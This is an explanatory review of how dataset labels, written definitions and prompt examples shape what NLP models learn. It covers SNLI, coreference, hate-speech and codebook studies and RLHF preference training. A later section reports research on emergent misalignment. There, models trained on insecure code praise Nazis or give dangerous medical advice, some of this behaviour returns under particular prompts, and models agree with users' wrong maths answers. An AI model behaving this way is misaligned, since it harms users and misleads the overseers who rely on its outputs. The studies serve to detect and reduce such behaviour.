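Blanck and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based model on SNLI after 75,000 of the training pairs had been replaced with new ones. A version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the hypotheses for the new pairs, under instructions like those given to SNLI's workers. The researchers then took 3,023 test pairs that the trained model had correctly labelled contradiction and swapped the premise and hypothesis in each. The model labelled 79.5% of the swapped pairs contradiction, 20.1% neutral and 0.4% entailment.

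The strict reading requires contradiction, and 79.5% of the answers fit it. Unless someone checks whether each new premise is possible, the possible-premise reading rules out only entailment, and 99.6% of the answers fit it. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the strict reading permits one label and the possible-premise reading permits two. A model that guessed at random would fit the strict reading a third of the time and the possible-premise reading two thirds.

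Checking whether the swapped premises are possible would remove most of this advantage. If b is possible, the possible-premise reading also requires the answer "contradiction", as with the pets on the couch. SNLI's workers had little reason to write impossible captions. All ten SNLI contradictions in Blanck and colleagues' prompt for DeepSeek-R1 describe possible scenes, such as "Swimmers race to the finish" and "A dog is asleep". If nearly all the swapped premises are possible, nearly all the neutral answers are wrong on both readings.

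Those answers must then have another explanation. Blanck and colleagues inspected 50 of them and found that 25 had a problem with reference. For example, the caption might be "A man is mowing a lawn" and the worker's false caption "The man is asleep". In that order, "the man" is clearly the man mowing the lawn. After the swap, "A man is mowing a lawn" comes second and seems to introduce somebody new, so neutral is a sensible answer. This is the old question of whether two sentences describe the same thing, and it has nothing to do with impossible premises. Among 50 swapped pairs that the model had labelled contradiction, only eight had the same problem.

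Another seven of the 50 neutral answers came from pairs that were arguably neutral in both directions. Caption length may also have contributed to the neutral answers. Swapping makes the caption the hypothesis, and captions tend to be longer than the sentences workers wrote. Gururangan and colleagues had found that long hypotheses are associated with the neutral label in SNLI.

The result also depends on the added training data. When Llama 3.3 rather than DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 75,000 extra pairs, the share of contradiction answers rose from 79.5% to 87.3%, while the share that fitted the possible-premise reading stayed at 99.6%. Both models learned mainly from SNLI's own labels, so those labels can't explain the increase.

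Blanck and colleagues conclude that the possible-premise reading fits the model better, but that they can't yet separate the two readings completely. The way SNLI's makers collected its premises is better evidence for the possible-premise reading than the model's answers are.

### Chains of inferences

Some of their other tests require the same label under both readings. If a entails b and b entails c, then a must entail c. The model predicted entailment from a to c for 96.8% of 2,975 such chains. If a caption entails one sentence and is neutral towards another, the first sentence must be neutral towards the second. For example, if a caption about two dogs leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, then "There are animals outdoors", which the caption entails, must leave it open too. The model predicted neutral for 95.6% of these pairs.

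These scores suggest that the model follows something close to strict inference, but people followed the rules less consistently. Two of the researchers labelled 20 chained pairs without knowing which labels the rules allowed, and the label they agreed on broke the rules for five pairs. In one of these, the premise described a man getting his feet wet in front of a wall with a picture of a face on it, and the hypothesis said that a man was outdoors. The rules required entailment, but the researchers chose neutral.

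We would expect such failures if annotators use Dagan and colleagues' looser "most likely true" standard. Two steps that each hold nine times out of ten may hold together only about eight times out of ten, so a chain of acceptable inferences can end in an unacceptable one. None of the three readings allows for this. Twenty pairs are too few to show how often it happens, and Blanck and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to plausibility or the exact meaning of a word.

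The model's consistency may also come partly from clues in the wording of the hypotheses. When b was neutral towards a caption and c contradicted b, both readings allowed either neutral or contradiction between the caption and c. The model chose contradiction 87% of the time, which suggests that it had partly learned what a contradictory hypothesis looks like. A version given only the hypotheses scored about 70% on SNLI's test set, compared with 91% for the full model.

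### Splitting a hypothesis into parts

Consistency tests can also work within a single pair. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split each hypothesis into small statements that follow from it. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee". The premise entails that people are climbing a tree but is neutral about whether they are brothers and whether they want a Frisbee, so the whole pair is neutral.

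They use three rules to connect the label of the whole hypothesis with the labels of its parts:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every part.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one part.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one part is neutral and the premise contradicts none of them.

One study tested six language models available in 2024 on 1,000 SNLI pairs. A small Llama model split each hypothesis into parts, and each tested model first decided which parts followed from the hypothesis, so that it wasn't judged on parts it rejected. The models labelled 82% to 90% of the whole pairs correctly, and their answers obeyed the consistency rules on 74% to 88% of pairs. On pairs a model labelled incorrectly, its answers obeyed the rules only 41% to 75% of the time. The most accurate model, GPT-4o mini, was less consistent than GPT-4o.

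The rule for contradiction isn't strictly valid. Take the premise "A child is holding exactly one balloon" and the hypothesis "The child is holding a red balloon and a blue balloon". The balloon could be either colour, so each part of the hypothesis is neutral, but the whole hypothesis contradicts the premise. A model that labels both parts and the whole correctly therefore breaks the rule. Some of the reported inconsistencies may be of this kind, though photo captions seldom give exact limits like "exactly one".

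Srikanth and Rudinger also tried to work out the label for the whole hypothesis from its parts, choosing entailment if the premise entailed all of them. This was less accurate than asking about the whole hypothesis. They suggest that the parts may be harder to judge, but the looser standard of entailment could also contribute, because five independent details that are each 90% likely are all true only 59% of the time.

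These models were given only 12 SNLI examples, in their prompts, so their inconsistencies are weak evidence about SNLI's labels. Splitting a hypothesis into parts is more useful for finding which inference a gold label depends on. One caption describes a father and daughter on a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is that two men are cutting grass by hand. The part "There are two people who are men" contradicts the caption only if the two people are the father and daughter. Collecting many such parts from pairs labelled contradiction could show how often the labels rely on the assumption of shared reference.

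### Fitting a written definition to the labels

Both methods so far start from rules that somebody has already thought of. A program can instead search for a definition that reproduces the gold labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goldsmith*, do this for projects whose experts can label a few examples but haven't yet written good guidelines. (Related methods extract written principles from people's choices between two chatbot answers.)

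One system starts with a short description of the task and 15 examples labelled by experts. A language model, GPT-5.5, uses the description to label the same 15 texts. The system compares the model's labels with the experts' and calculates a penalty for each mistake. It then shows the worst mistakes to a language model acting as an editor, which proposes a revised description. The editor must write general rules and may not copy in the answers. The system tests the revision on the same 15 texts and keeps it only if the total penalty falls. This repeats until every example passes or several revisions in a row fail to help.

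The main test was to mark the names of people, organisations and places in texts from 52 languages. Goldsmith's final definition reproduced the experts' labels on 14 of the 15 examples. The best of three rival search methods reached 12, and a language model that rewrote the description without seeing any mistakes reached seven.

On new texts, the fitted definition raised F1 only slightly, from 72.35 with the original description to 72.83. Adding relevant labelled examples to the prompt raised it to 73.98, and correcting 193 doubtful items and reusing them as examples raised it to 81.74. Li and colleagues also ran this full process with the original description and got 66.61, which they take as evidence that the definition matters. That figure is puzzling, because the same description scored 72.35 without examples or corrections.

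A definition can fit 15 examples well without describing the whole task, just as Rules A and B both fit a set of labels that includes no questions. Using more of a finished dataset and setting some labels aside for testing would reduce this problem. It wouldn't help with cases the dataset doesn't contain, such as impossible premises in SNLI.

The fitted text also depends on the model used. With the same definition and no corrections, four language models scored between 71.60 and 76.60. A definition found this way therefore works for a particular model, and another model or a human annotator might apply it differently. Li and colleagues tested names, relations between names and reports of drug side effects, but not NLI. If a search on SNLI produced a rule such as "assume that both sentences describe the same scene", that would be useful evidence of an unwritten convention, which new annotators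 could check.

### Coreference datasets with different definitions

Datasets that share a task name can encode different tasks. FraCaS, the PASCAL challenges and SNLI all test inference, but linguists wrote FraCaS mainly to test logic, while the PASCAL texts often require knowledge of the world. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues gave 15 FraCaS problems to 46 people and told them to use only the information in the sentences. The participants' answers mostly matched FraCaS on problems where its answer is yes or no. Their answers varied more on problems where FraCaS has no definite answer, and some participants said yes to these, possibly because they used background knowledge anyway.

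The effect of such differences is clearer in coreference resolution, the task of finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, because its datasets have explicit rules about grammar. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) compares the documentation of three large datasets.

| Kind of expression | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
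|---|---|---|---|
| General nouns, as in "dogs can bark" | counts only in some cases, such as with a pronoun | counts | counts |
| Verbs, as in "it will grow" | can count | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| "Abe, the chef" | doesn't count | counts | doesn't count |
| "He is the teacher" | doesn't count | counts | doesn't count |
| "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | counts for most proper nouns | counts | no explicit restriction |

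One PreCo text warns that melting permafrost can destroy trees, then explains that trees fall into holes in the ground. PreCo's annotations link the two mentions of trees, but a program trained on OntoNotes didn't, probably because it had learned from OntoNotes not to link such mentions.

Porada and colleagues trained the same program, LingMess, on each dataset and tested it on the others. The table gives F1 on PreCo's test texts.

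| Expressions tested | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| General nouns | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Words like "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | 5.0 | 77.1 |
| "He is the teacher" | 0.8 | 63.7 |

The program trained on OntoNotes fails almost completely on expressions that OntoNotes treats differently, although the overall difference of 12 points suggests only a moderate failure to generalise. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), the kinds of coreference in this analysis make up as much as 34% of the coreferring expressions in some datasets.

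The mismatch causes errors in the other direction too. OntoNotes's test texts contain 12 expressions labelled as coreferring in sentences like "He is the teacher", but the program trained on PreCo marked 1,158. Most of these count as mistakes, although many would be correct under PreCo's rules.

A program can fail on a new dataset even when its guidelines match those of the training data. The program trained on OntoNotes scored 79.5 on OntoNotes but 65.7 on OntoGUM, which follows the same guidelines. The texts differ, and the makers of the two datasets also seem to have interpreted the guidelines differently. For example, a program linked "itself" to the whole phrase "the bed itself", a kind of link that OntoGUM's makers had removed.

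Even the training and test data from one dataset can be labelled inconsistently. On the Phrase Detectives test data, the program trained on OntoNotes scored 69.8, while the one trained on Phrase Detectives itself scored only 36.8. Players of an online game labelled the training data, and experts labelled the test data. This may explain part of the difference, but Porada and colleagues didn't test it.

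### Hate-speech datasets and their definitions

Hate-speech datasets differ at least as much, and their definitions are often harder to apply. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compare the definitions of six datasets. One lists 11 criteria, which include criticising a minority without a well-founded argument and supporting certain hashtags. Another covers language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. A third covers only immigrants and women, and includes describing immigrants as a threat to national security. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that very few computer-science papers on hate speech state which definition they use.

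Fortuna and colleagues also found a dataset whose labels contradict its guidelines. The instructions for a large set of Wikipedia comments present obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate as types of toxicity, so every comment with one of those labels should also be labelled "toxic". But 317 obscene comments and 301 insulting ones are not, though these are a small share of the almost 160,000 comments. Anyone with the labels can run this kind of check without training a model.

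They then ran Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, on all six datasets. F1 for the category they had standardised as hate speech varied widely between datasets. They attribute this partly to the definitions, but the proportions of hateful and harmless texts also matter. The dataset with the highest F1 has about one hateful tweet for every three harmless ones. In the Wikipedia comments, harmless texts outnumber harmful ones of every type by almost nine to one, which gives a classifier many more chances to label a harmless text as harmful.

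In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested more directly whether models learn the definitions. They broke the definitions of six datasets into separate questions, such as which groups can be targets, whether these include dominant groups such as men and white people, and whether stereotypes count. They marked whether each definition included, excluded or did not mention each point. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on short, clear examples, relabelled to match that dataset's definition.

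All the models did much worse on these examples than on their own datasets' test sets, and most of them missed things that the definitions explicitly included. The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus's definition includes men as possible targets, but models trained on the corpus didn't detect hatred of men. In its training data, 408 of the 528 posts that mention men are labelled "not hateful". Many of those labels may be right, since most remarks about men aren't hateful, but one post calling men trash is labelled "hateful" and two similar posts aren't.

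Models trained on the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset made the opposite mistake. The dataset's definition of hate speech excludes attacks on white people, but the models labelled such attacks as hateful. About two thirds of the training posts that contain the word "white" are hateful, often because they claim that white people are superior. The models may have learned to associate the word with hatred regardless of the target.

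With coreference, differences between definitions matched the errors closely, but when Khurana and colleagues tested each model on the other hate-speech datasets, models didn't do better on datasets with definitions similar to that of their training data. Models trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset did best everywhere, recognising 90% of the hateful texts in one other dataset and 95% in another.

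This comparison measures only the share of hateful texts that a model detected, so a model that labelled every text hateful would have scored 100%. More than half of the Dynamically Generated dataset is hateful, which may have made models trained on it more likely to label texts hateful. When the researchers reduced the share of hateful examples in the training data, their results on other datasets fell considerably. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about choosing a dataset by its definition. For five of the six datasets, Khurana and colleagues had only the definition in the original paper, not the guidelines that annotators followed.

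### When a score supports a claim about the named task

A score is good evidence about the named task only if the dataset meets Schlangen's two conditions: its labels are correct under the task's description, and its examples are representative. If the labels are wrong under that description, a better score can mean that a model has copied the annotators' departures from it. A model that ignores hatred of men could do well on the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, because the corpus's test labels probably have the same inconsistencies as its training labels. Khurana and colleagues' clear examples, relabelled to fit the definition, are a better test of the stated task, though they leave out subtle cases.

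SNLI meets the second condition less well. A high score on SNLI supports the claim that a model can judge sentences about a photographed scene roughly as SNLI's workers did, but not claims about questions, general statements or sentences from two different newspapers, even if every label is correct.

Testing on several datasets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When two coreference models, LinkAppend and LingMess, were both trained on OntoNotes, LinkAppend did better on four of five datasets, but LingMess won on LitBank, 65.5 to 64.3. Porada and colleagues note that LitBank labels only pronouns and certain kinds of noun phrase, such as those for people and places. LingMess tends to mark fewer expressions, so it may have won because LitBank labels fewer, rather than because it is better at finding coreference in fiction.

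They recommend reporting scores separately for each kind of expression and stating which definition each dataset uses. Testing only the kinds of coreference that every dataset counts can be hard, because it isn't always clear what those are. For example, general nouns count in OntoNotes in some sentences but not in others.

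## Giving a language model a definition, examples or both

A language model's prompt can include definitions of the labels, which an ordinary classifier never receives. For example, someone labelling an NLI dataset can write "If the premise is a question, choose neutral" instead of collecting thousands of questions labelled neutral. If the policy changes later, rewriting that sentence may be enough.

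A language model learns a meaning for words like "contradiction" or "protest" in pretraining, and a label's name can lead it to apply that meaning. Any examples in the prompt also suggest a rule. The definition, the name and the examples usually lead to the same answer, so a correct label doesn't show which of them the model relied on. To find out, researchers need to test cases where they lead to different answers.

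### Changing the definition

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the definition in a prompt affects the labels. For each of six concepts, they took four or five competing definitions from codebooks and studies. Three language models labelled the same texts under each definition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models could choose "include", "exclude" or, if the text lacked a fact the definition required, "indeterminate".

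Mamaev and colleagues compared the labels for every pair of competing definitions of a concept. They call the average share of texts whose label changed "definition sensitivity". This number is hard to interpret alone, because competing definitions differ in wording as well as meaning, and language models sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. For example, a 15% change in labels under a new definition would mean little if rewording the old one changed 14%. So they also wrote two paraphrases of each of seven definitions, keeping the requirements the same, and measured the share of labels that changed between wordings, which they call the "paraphrase floor".

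The table gives the percentage of labels that changed with a competing definition, followed in brackets by the percentage that changed with a paraphrase.

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 (5.6) | 44.1 (8.7) | 47.1 (12.0) |
| Assassination | 53.7 (11.7) | 40.3 (15.2) | 48.6 (12.1) |
| Terrorism | 41.1 (13.8) | 22.1 (10.9) | 38.8 (13.9) |
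| Hate speech | 3.4 (1.6) | 5.0 (2.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 (7.6) | 30.4 (11.8) | 21.0 (11.8) |
| Fake news | 17.2 (9.7) | 14.3 (4.9) | 61.0 (22.2) |

Competing definitions changed 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as paraphrases did. Competing definitions probably differ more in wording than paraphrases do, so wording could explain part of this difference. Individual texts are better evidence that the definitions' requirements mattered. In one text, about a dozen people outside a high school ask a school board member to resign. One definition of protest requires at least three participants and another requires 50. All three models counted the text as a protest under the first definition and excluded it under the second, citing the minimum of 50.

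The models' labels also changed when a real codebook was revised. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting pickets by striking workers in its 2024 edition. When Gemma labelled 3,249 texts under the 2021 and 2024 definitions, 264 labels changed from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 changed the other way. The other two models showed the same pattern.

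The table's sensitivity figures for hate speech might be much higher for a sample with more borderline posts. No definition led any model to include more than 3.3% of the texts, so the labels could differ between definitions on only a few texts. Claude Sonnet 5's 61% for fake news is misleadingly high. The texts were single-sentence claims, and most definitions of fake news require facts that these claims didn't contain. Under most of the prompts, Sonnet gave nearly every text the same label, sometimes "exclude" and sometimes "indeterminate". When the researchers ran one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

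Sonnet also changed about 12% of its labels on a small set of assassination texts when it simply labelled them again. It changed as many after a paraphrase, so its paraphrase floor for that concept may be entirely random variation.

A definition can affect a model's labels even when the model doesn't apply it correctly. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that one required the attack to succeed, so any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. But of the texts that the models labelled "include" under the stricter definition, 4.5% to 9.6% were not labelled "include" under the looser one.

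### Definitions that don't match the label's name

The competing definitions of protest all describe something that people might reasonably call a protest. Giving a label a definition that doesn't fit its name is a harder test.

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed simpler checks that researchers can run before anyone has labelled any texts. These include whether the model uses only labels from the codebook and whether it can name the right label when given its definition word for word. They also changed the order of the categories, which affected the answers of every model they tested. Mamaev and colleagues cite Halterman and Keith's further finding that, in prompts without the rest of the codebook, F1 was higher when the definitions were left out too.

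Detailed guidance can still improve accuracy. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) had four open models classify political events. Average F1 rose from 45.7 with only the label names to 63.3 with clearer definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the labels in a set of 312 texts, and the models performed poorly when the researchers assigned the label names to different definitions. A fuller entry may help a model apply a label's usual meaning without getting it to apply an unusual one.

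Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, examined this more closely by moving every definition in a codebook to a different label. For example, the definition of assassination might appear under "terrorism". A model that followed the codebook would then label an assassination "terrorism", while one that relied on the label's name would still choose "assassination". The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, a small model, averaged over ten rearrangements.

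| Texts | Matched the moved definition | Matched the original label | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Mistral's 11% match with the moved definitions in the protest codebook is no evidence that it followed them, because choosing at random among the eight labels would give 12.5%. On the other two sets of texts, most of its answers matched neither the moved definition nor the label name, so the rearrangement seems to have disrupted its labelling more often than it made the model rely on the names. In smaller tests, Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, matched the moved definition for about a quarter of the texts in each of the two news datasets, but for none of the manifesto sentences.

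The apparent conflict between these results and those of Mamaev and colleagues may come from differences between the tests. A minimum crowd of 50 is a believable part of a definition of protest, whereas a definition of assassination under the heading "terrorism" looks like a mistake that a sensible human coder might correct. Mamaev and colleagues also used newer models, and the labels "include" and "exclude", which don't suggest any particular meaning of protest. Together, the two studies suggest that a definition can move the boundary of a familiar category more easily than it can replace the category's meaning.

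Further training on labelled examples made the original meanings harder to replace. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on human labels from each of the three datasets. With the rearranged codebooks, the trained models agreed with the original labels 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before. Agreement with the moved definitions rose reliably in only one of the six cases, by two points. The models also became more accurate with the ordinary codebooks, so a better test score didn't mean that they followed the written definitions more closely.

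### When the examples fit more than one rule

Examples in a prompt, like examples in a dataset, can fit several rules. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test of how people and models deal with this ambiguity. Each sentence in the test has two features that could determine its label. Suppose "The bear is in the meadow" is labelled X and "The researcher is in the museum" is labelled Y. X could mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor place, so "The bear is in the museum" could get either label.

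When people and models saw two such examples and an instruction that didn't name the category, most were right about half the time. When the instruction named the category, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. The best of OpenAI's models, which had been trained with human feedback, came close, but most others did poorly. People also defaulted to checking whether the sentence contained a negation, so they always answered correctly when that was the relevant feature, even without being told.

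More examples can also reveal the rule. If the two features vary independently, the first example shows which letter would go with each value of the wrong feature, and every later example has an even chance of ruling that feature out. The wrong feature therefore still fits after n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/2 after two examples and 1/16 after five. With up to 20 examples, the best model did better than people, though no model did as well as an ideal learner. Models that weren't trained on human feedback also improved greatly on new tasks after further training on ambiguous examples.

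In real datasets, the features may never vary independently. A written sentence about questions can distinguish Rule A from Rule B even if the dataset contains no questions.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* compared several ways of steering GPT-3 models towards one of two rules. The prompts contained 16 examples that fitted both rules. One rule was the usual task, such as judging sentiment or entailment, and the other was less usual, such as sorting texts by length or topic. The table shows the share of test answers that followed the less usual rule when the researchers wanted the models to use it.

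| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Use meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Add an instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explain the label after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Include examples that fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction helped only the model trained to follow instructions. Even for that model, examples that ruled out the usual task raised the figure only to about half, and explaining each label worked better. On MNLI, the original model tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, and the newer version on entailment. A strong tendency can help when it matches the intended task, but it makes other tasks harder to specify.

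Mishra and colleagues found that examples also strongly influenced Mistral and Llama 3.3, both now old models. They selected the labelled texts most similar to each new text and put them in the prompt with the codebook. When they moved all the definitions to different labels but left the examples unchanged, Mistral's average F1 under the new definitions was about 2. When they relabelled the examples to match, its F1 rose to between 49 and 70, depending on the dataset.

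They also tried the opposite conflict, with correct definitions and wrong examples. For the reports from Pakistan, they swapped "assassination" and "terrorism" in the examples. With these examples and no codebook, Mistral's F1 was 40.7. Adding the original codebook raised it only to 45.5, compared with 77.4 when the examples were also correct.

Even when examples improve accuracy, the model may make little use of the definition. Adding 20 similar examples to the codebook raised Mistral's F1 on the reports from Pakistan from 54.8 to 77.4. Giving each text the most common label among its 20 examples achieved 93% of that gain without a language model reading the codebook.

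### How a stated purpose changes what examples teach

The purpose given in a training prompt can also change what a model learns from the same answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on coding requests answered with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled coding tasks.

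Betley and colleagues trained control models on secure answers to the same requests, and these models didn't misbehave, so training on code was not enough to cause the problem. They trained other control models on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on ordinary questions either, so the difference must have come from the requests.

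The examples here are whole answers rather than labels, but they also fit more than one rule. The original examples could teach a model to harm users without telling them. When users ask for insecure code, the same answers also fit the rule "do what the user asks". Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate request explains the answer, with no need to assume bad intent.

### Inoculation prompting

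Two groups developed this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting in October 2025. In the training prompts, developers ask for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn. They remove that instruction when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on answers to maths questions written entirely in Spanish capitals. They trained one version of a small Qwen model with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish". When they replaced this with a neutral prompt asking for concise answers, 75% of its answers were in English capitals. A second version, trained with an instruction to use capitals, wrote ordinary lower-case Spanish 96% of the time. Without either instruction, training almost never separated the two habits. When the neutral prompt didn't ask for concise answers, however, the first version wrote in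 English capitals only 35% of the time.

Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts when training models on insecure code. The trained models still wrote insecure code, but almost never misbehaved on other subjects by default. An instruction that mentioned code but not errors didn't help, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the training penalty and therefore the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general.

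Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method on labels that fitted two rules. They trained a Llama model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower score, so the model could learn either to judge sentiment or to look for mentions of ambiance. The test data reversed this connection.

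During training, the researchers told the model that reviews about ambiance had higher scores. The best version of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Similar instructions about food or shoe size worked much less well. One could try the same method on SNLI by telling a model during training that hypotheses containing "nobody" are usually contradictions.

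Developers have to know which unwanted rule to describe, and small changes in wording can matter. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. The training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, so developers can use that to choose between them. This selection method didn't help with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

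### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

Later work found that when the training data include a stated purpose, the model often still learns the unwanted behaviour but shows it only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code requested for legitimate reasons. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts mentioned preparing materials for a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

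Inoculation prompting has the same limitation. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the instruction openly asks for malice.

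Harmless prompts can also bring the behaviour back, which is stronger evidence that it remains. Dubiński and colleagues found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could produce misaligned answers from models trained this way, and Tan and colleagues found the same for "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that even a prompt negating an inoculation instruction often brought misaligned behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues found that the model's internal activity was a better predictor of which prompts would do this than the prompts' wording, so developers can't find them all by looking for similar phrases.

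The risk depends on how the developers train the model. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation instruction while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the instruction after training, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. They also cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Those tests didn't restore the training instruction.

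If every training example contains the inoculation instruction, none shows how the model should behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using examples with the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted one for 5% of the data. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training, while the other examples kept the inoculation instruction. Across six experiments, the models showed less of the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, and on average retained more of the wanted behaviour.

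The additional examples separate "always behave this way" from "behave this way when asked", much as a question in an NLI dataset separates Rule A from Rule B. They have to be chosen carefully, because the unwanted behaviour became considerably more common when Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put examples of it into the clean set.

### Making definitions and examples agree

Suppose a researcher has been using a language model to label news reports, giving it the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of protest and some labelled examples, and now wants to use the 2024 definition. If the researcher changes only the definition, an old example may still label picketing nurses as a protest, and the model could easily follow that example instead of the new definition. The researcher needs to relabel every example that the revision affects and, if the model was trained on the old labels,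 probably retrain it.

A definition is most useful when someone can state the boundary clearly, for example by setting a minimum crowd size or excluding strikes. It can also cover cases that have no examples yet. It should include what to do when a text leaves out a necessary fact. Otherwise, the model may apply its own default label. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (2024) reports that adapting a human codebook for GPT also revealed what its writers had taken for granted, which improved their understanding of the categories.

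Examples help most when a definition depends on words that need interpretation, such as "clearly" or "relevant". *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) recommends adding context or examples when a model does badly because the codebook is underspecified. Pairs of borderline cases, such as a text that only just qualifies and a similar one that doesn't, are especially informative. The examples should vary in other ways, so that the model doesn't mistake an incidental feature for the rule.

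Four checks can show whether the definition and the examples agree, and whether the model uses both:

1. Ask someone who hasn't seen the examples' labels to label them from the definition alone. If the answers differ, either an example is wrong or the definition has a gap.
2. Label the same new texts with only the definition, with only the examples, and with both. Read the texts whose labels change, and have people label a sample of them under the current definition.
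3. Run the same prompt twice, then paraphrase the definition and reverse the order of its entries. The label changes this causes show how much variation to expect when the rules stay the same.
4. Reverse one clause, such as the exclusion of strikes, and relabel the examples it affects. The model's labels should change for reports of strikes and stay mostly the same for everything else.

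## Preference labels and the written rules behind them

Developers of chat models also collect preference labels, which are much vaguer than labels such as "protest" or "contradiction". They show an annotator two answers to the same request and ask which is better, and the annotator's choice is the label. The guidelines may define "better" only by a few broad qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty.

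### From a choice to a chat model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (36 for a ranking of nine) and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on new prompts to produce answers that scored highly.

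The reward model turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into a prediction:

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the first. A one-point lead for the first answer raises that to 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the annotators' choices, but it doesn't use the annotators' reasons. If the preferred answers are usually both longer and more accurate, the model can learn to score length, accuracy or a mixture, because many rules fit the same labels.

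The last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A. A reward model that predicts this exactly gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. OpenAI's basic training objective for the chat model was the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

OpenAI set β to 0.02. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, this objective is highest when the trained model writes A 1.5^(1/0.02) = 1.5⁵⁰ times as often as B, or about 640 million times as often. Real training stops far short of that, but nothing in the objective would make the model split its answers 60–40 as the annotators did.

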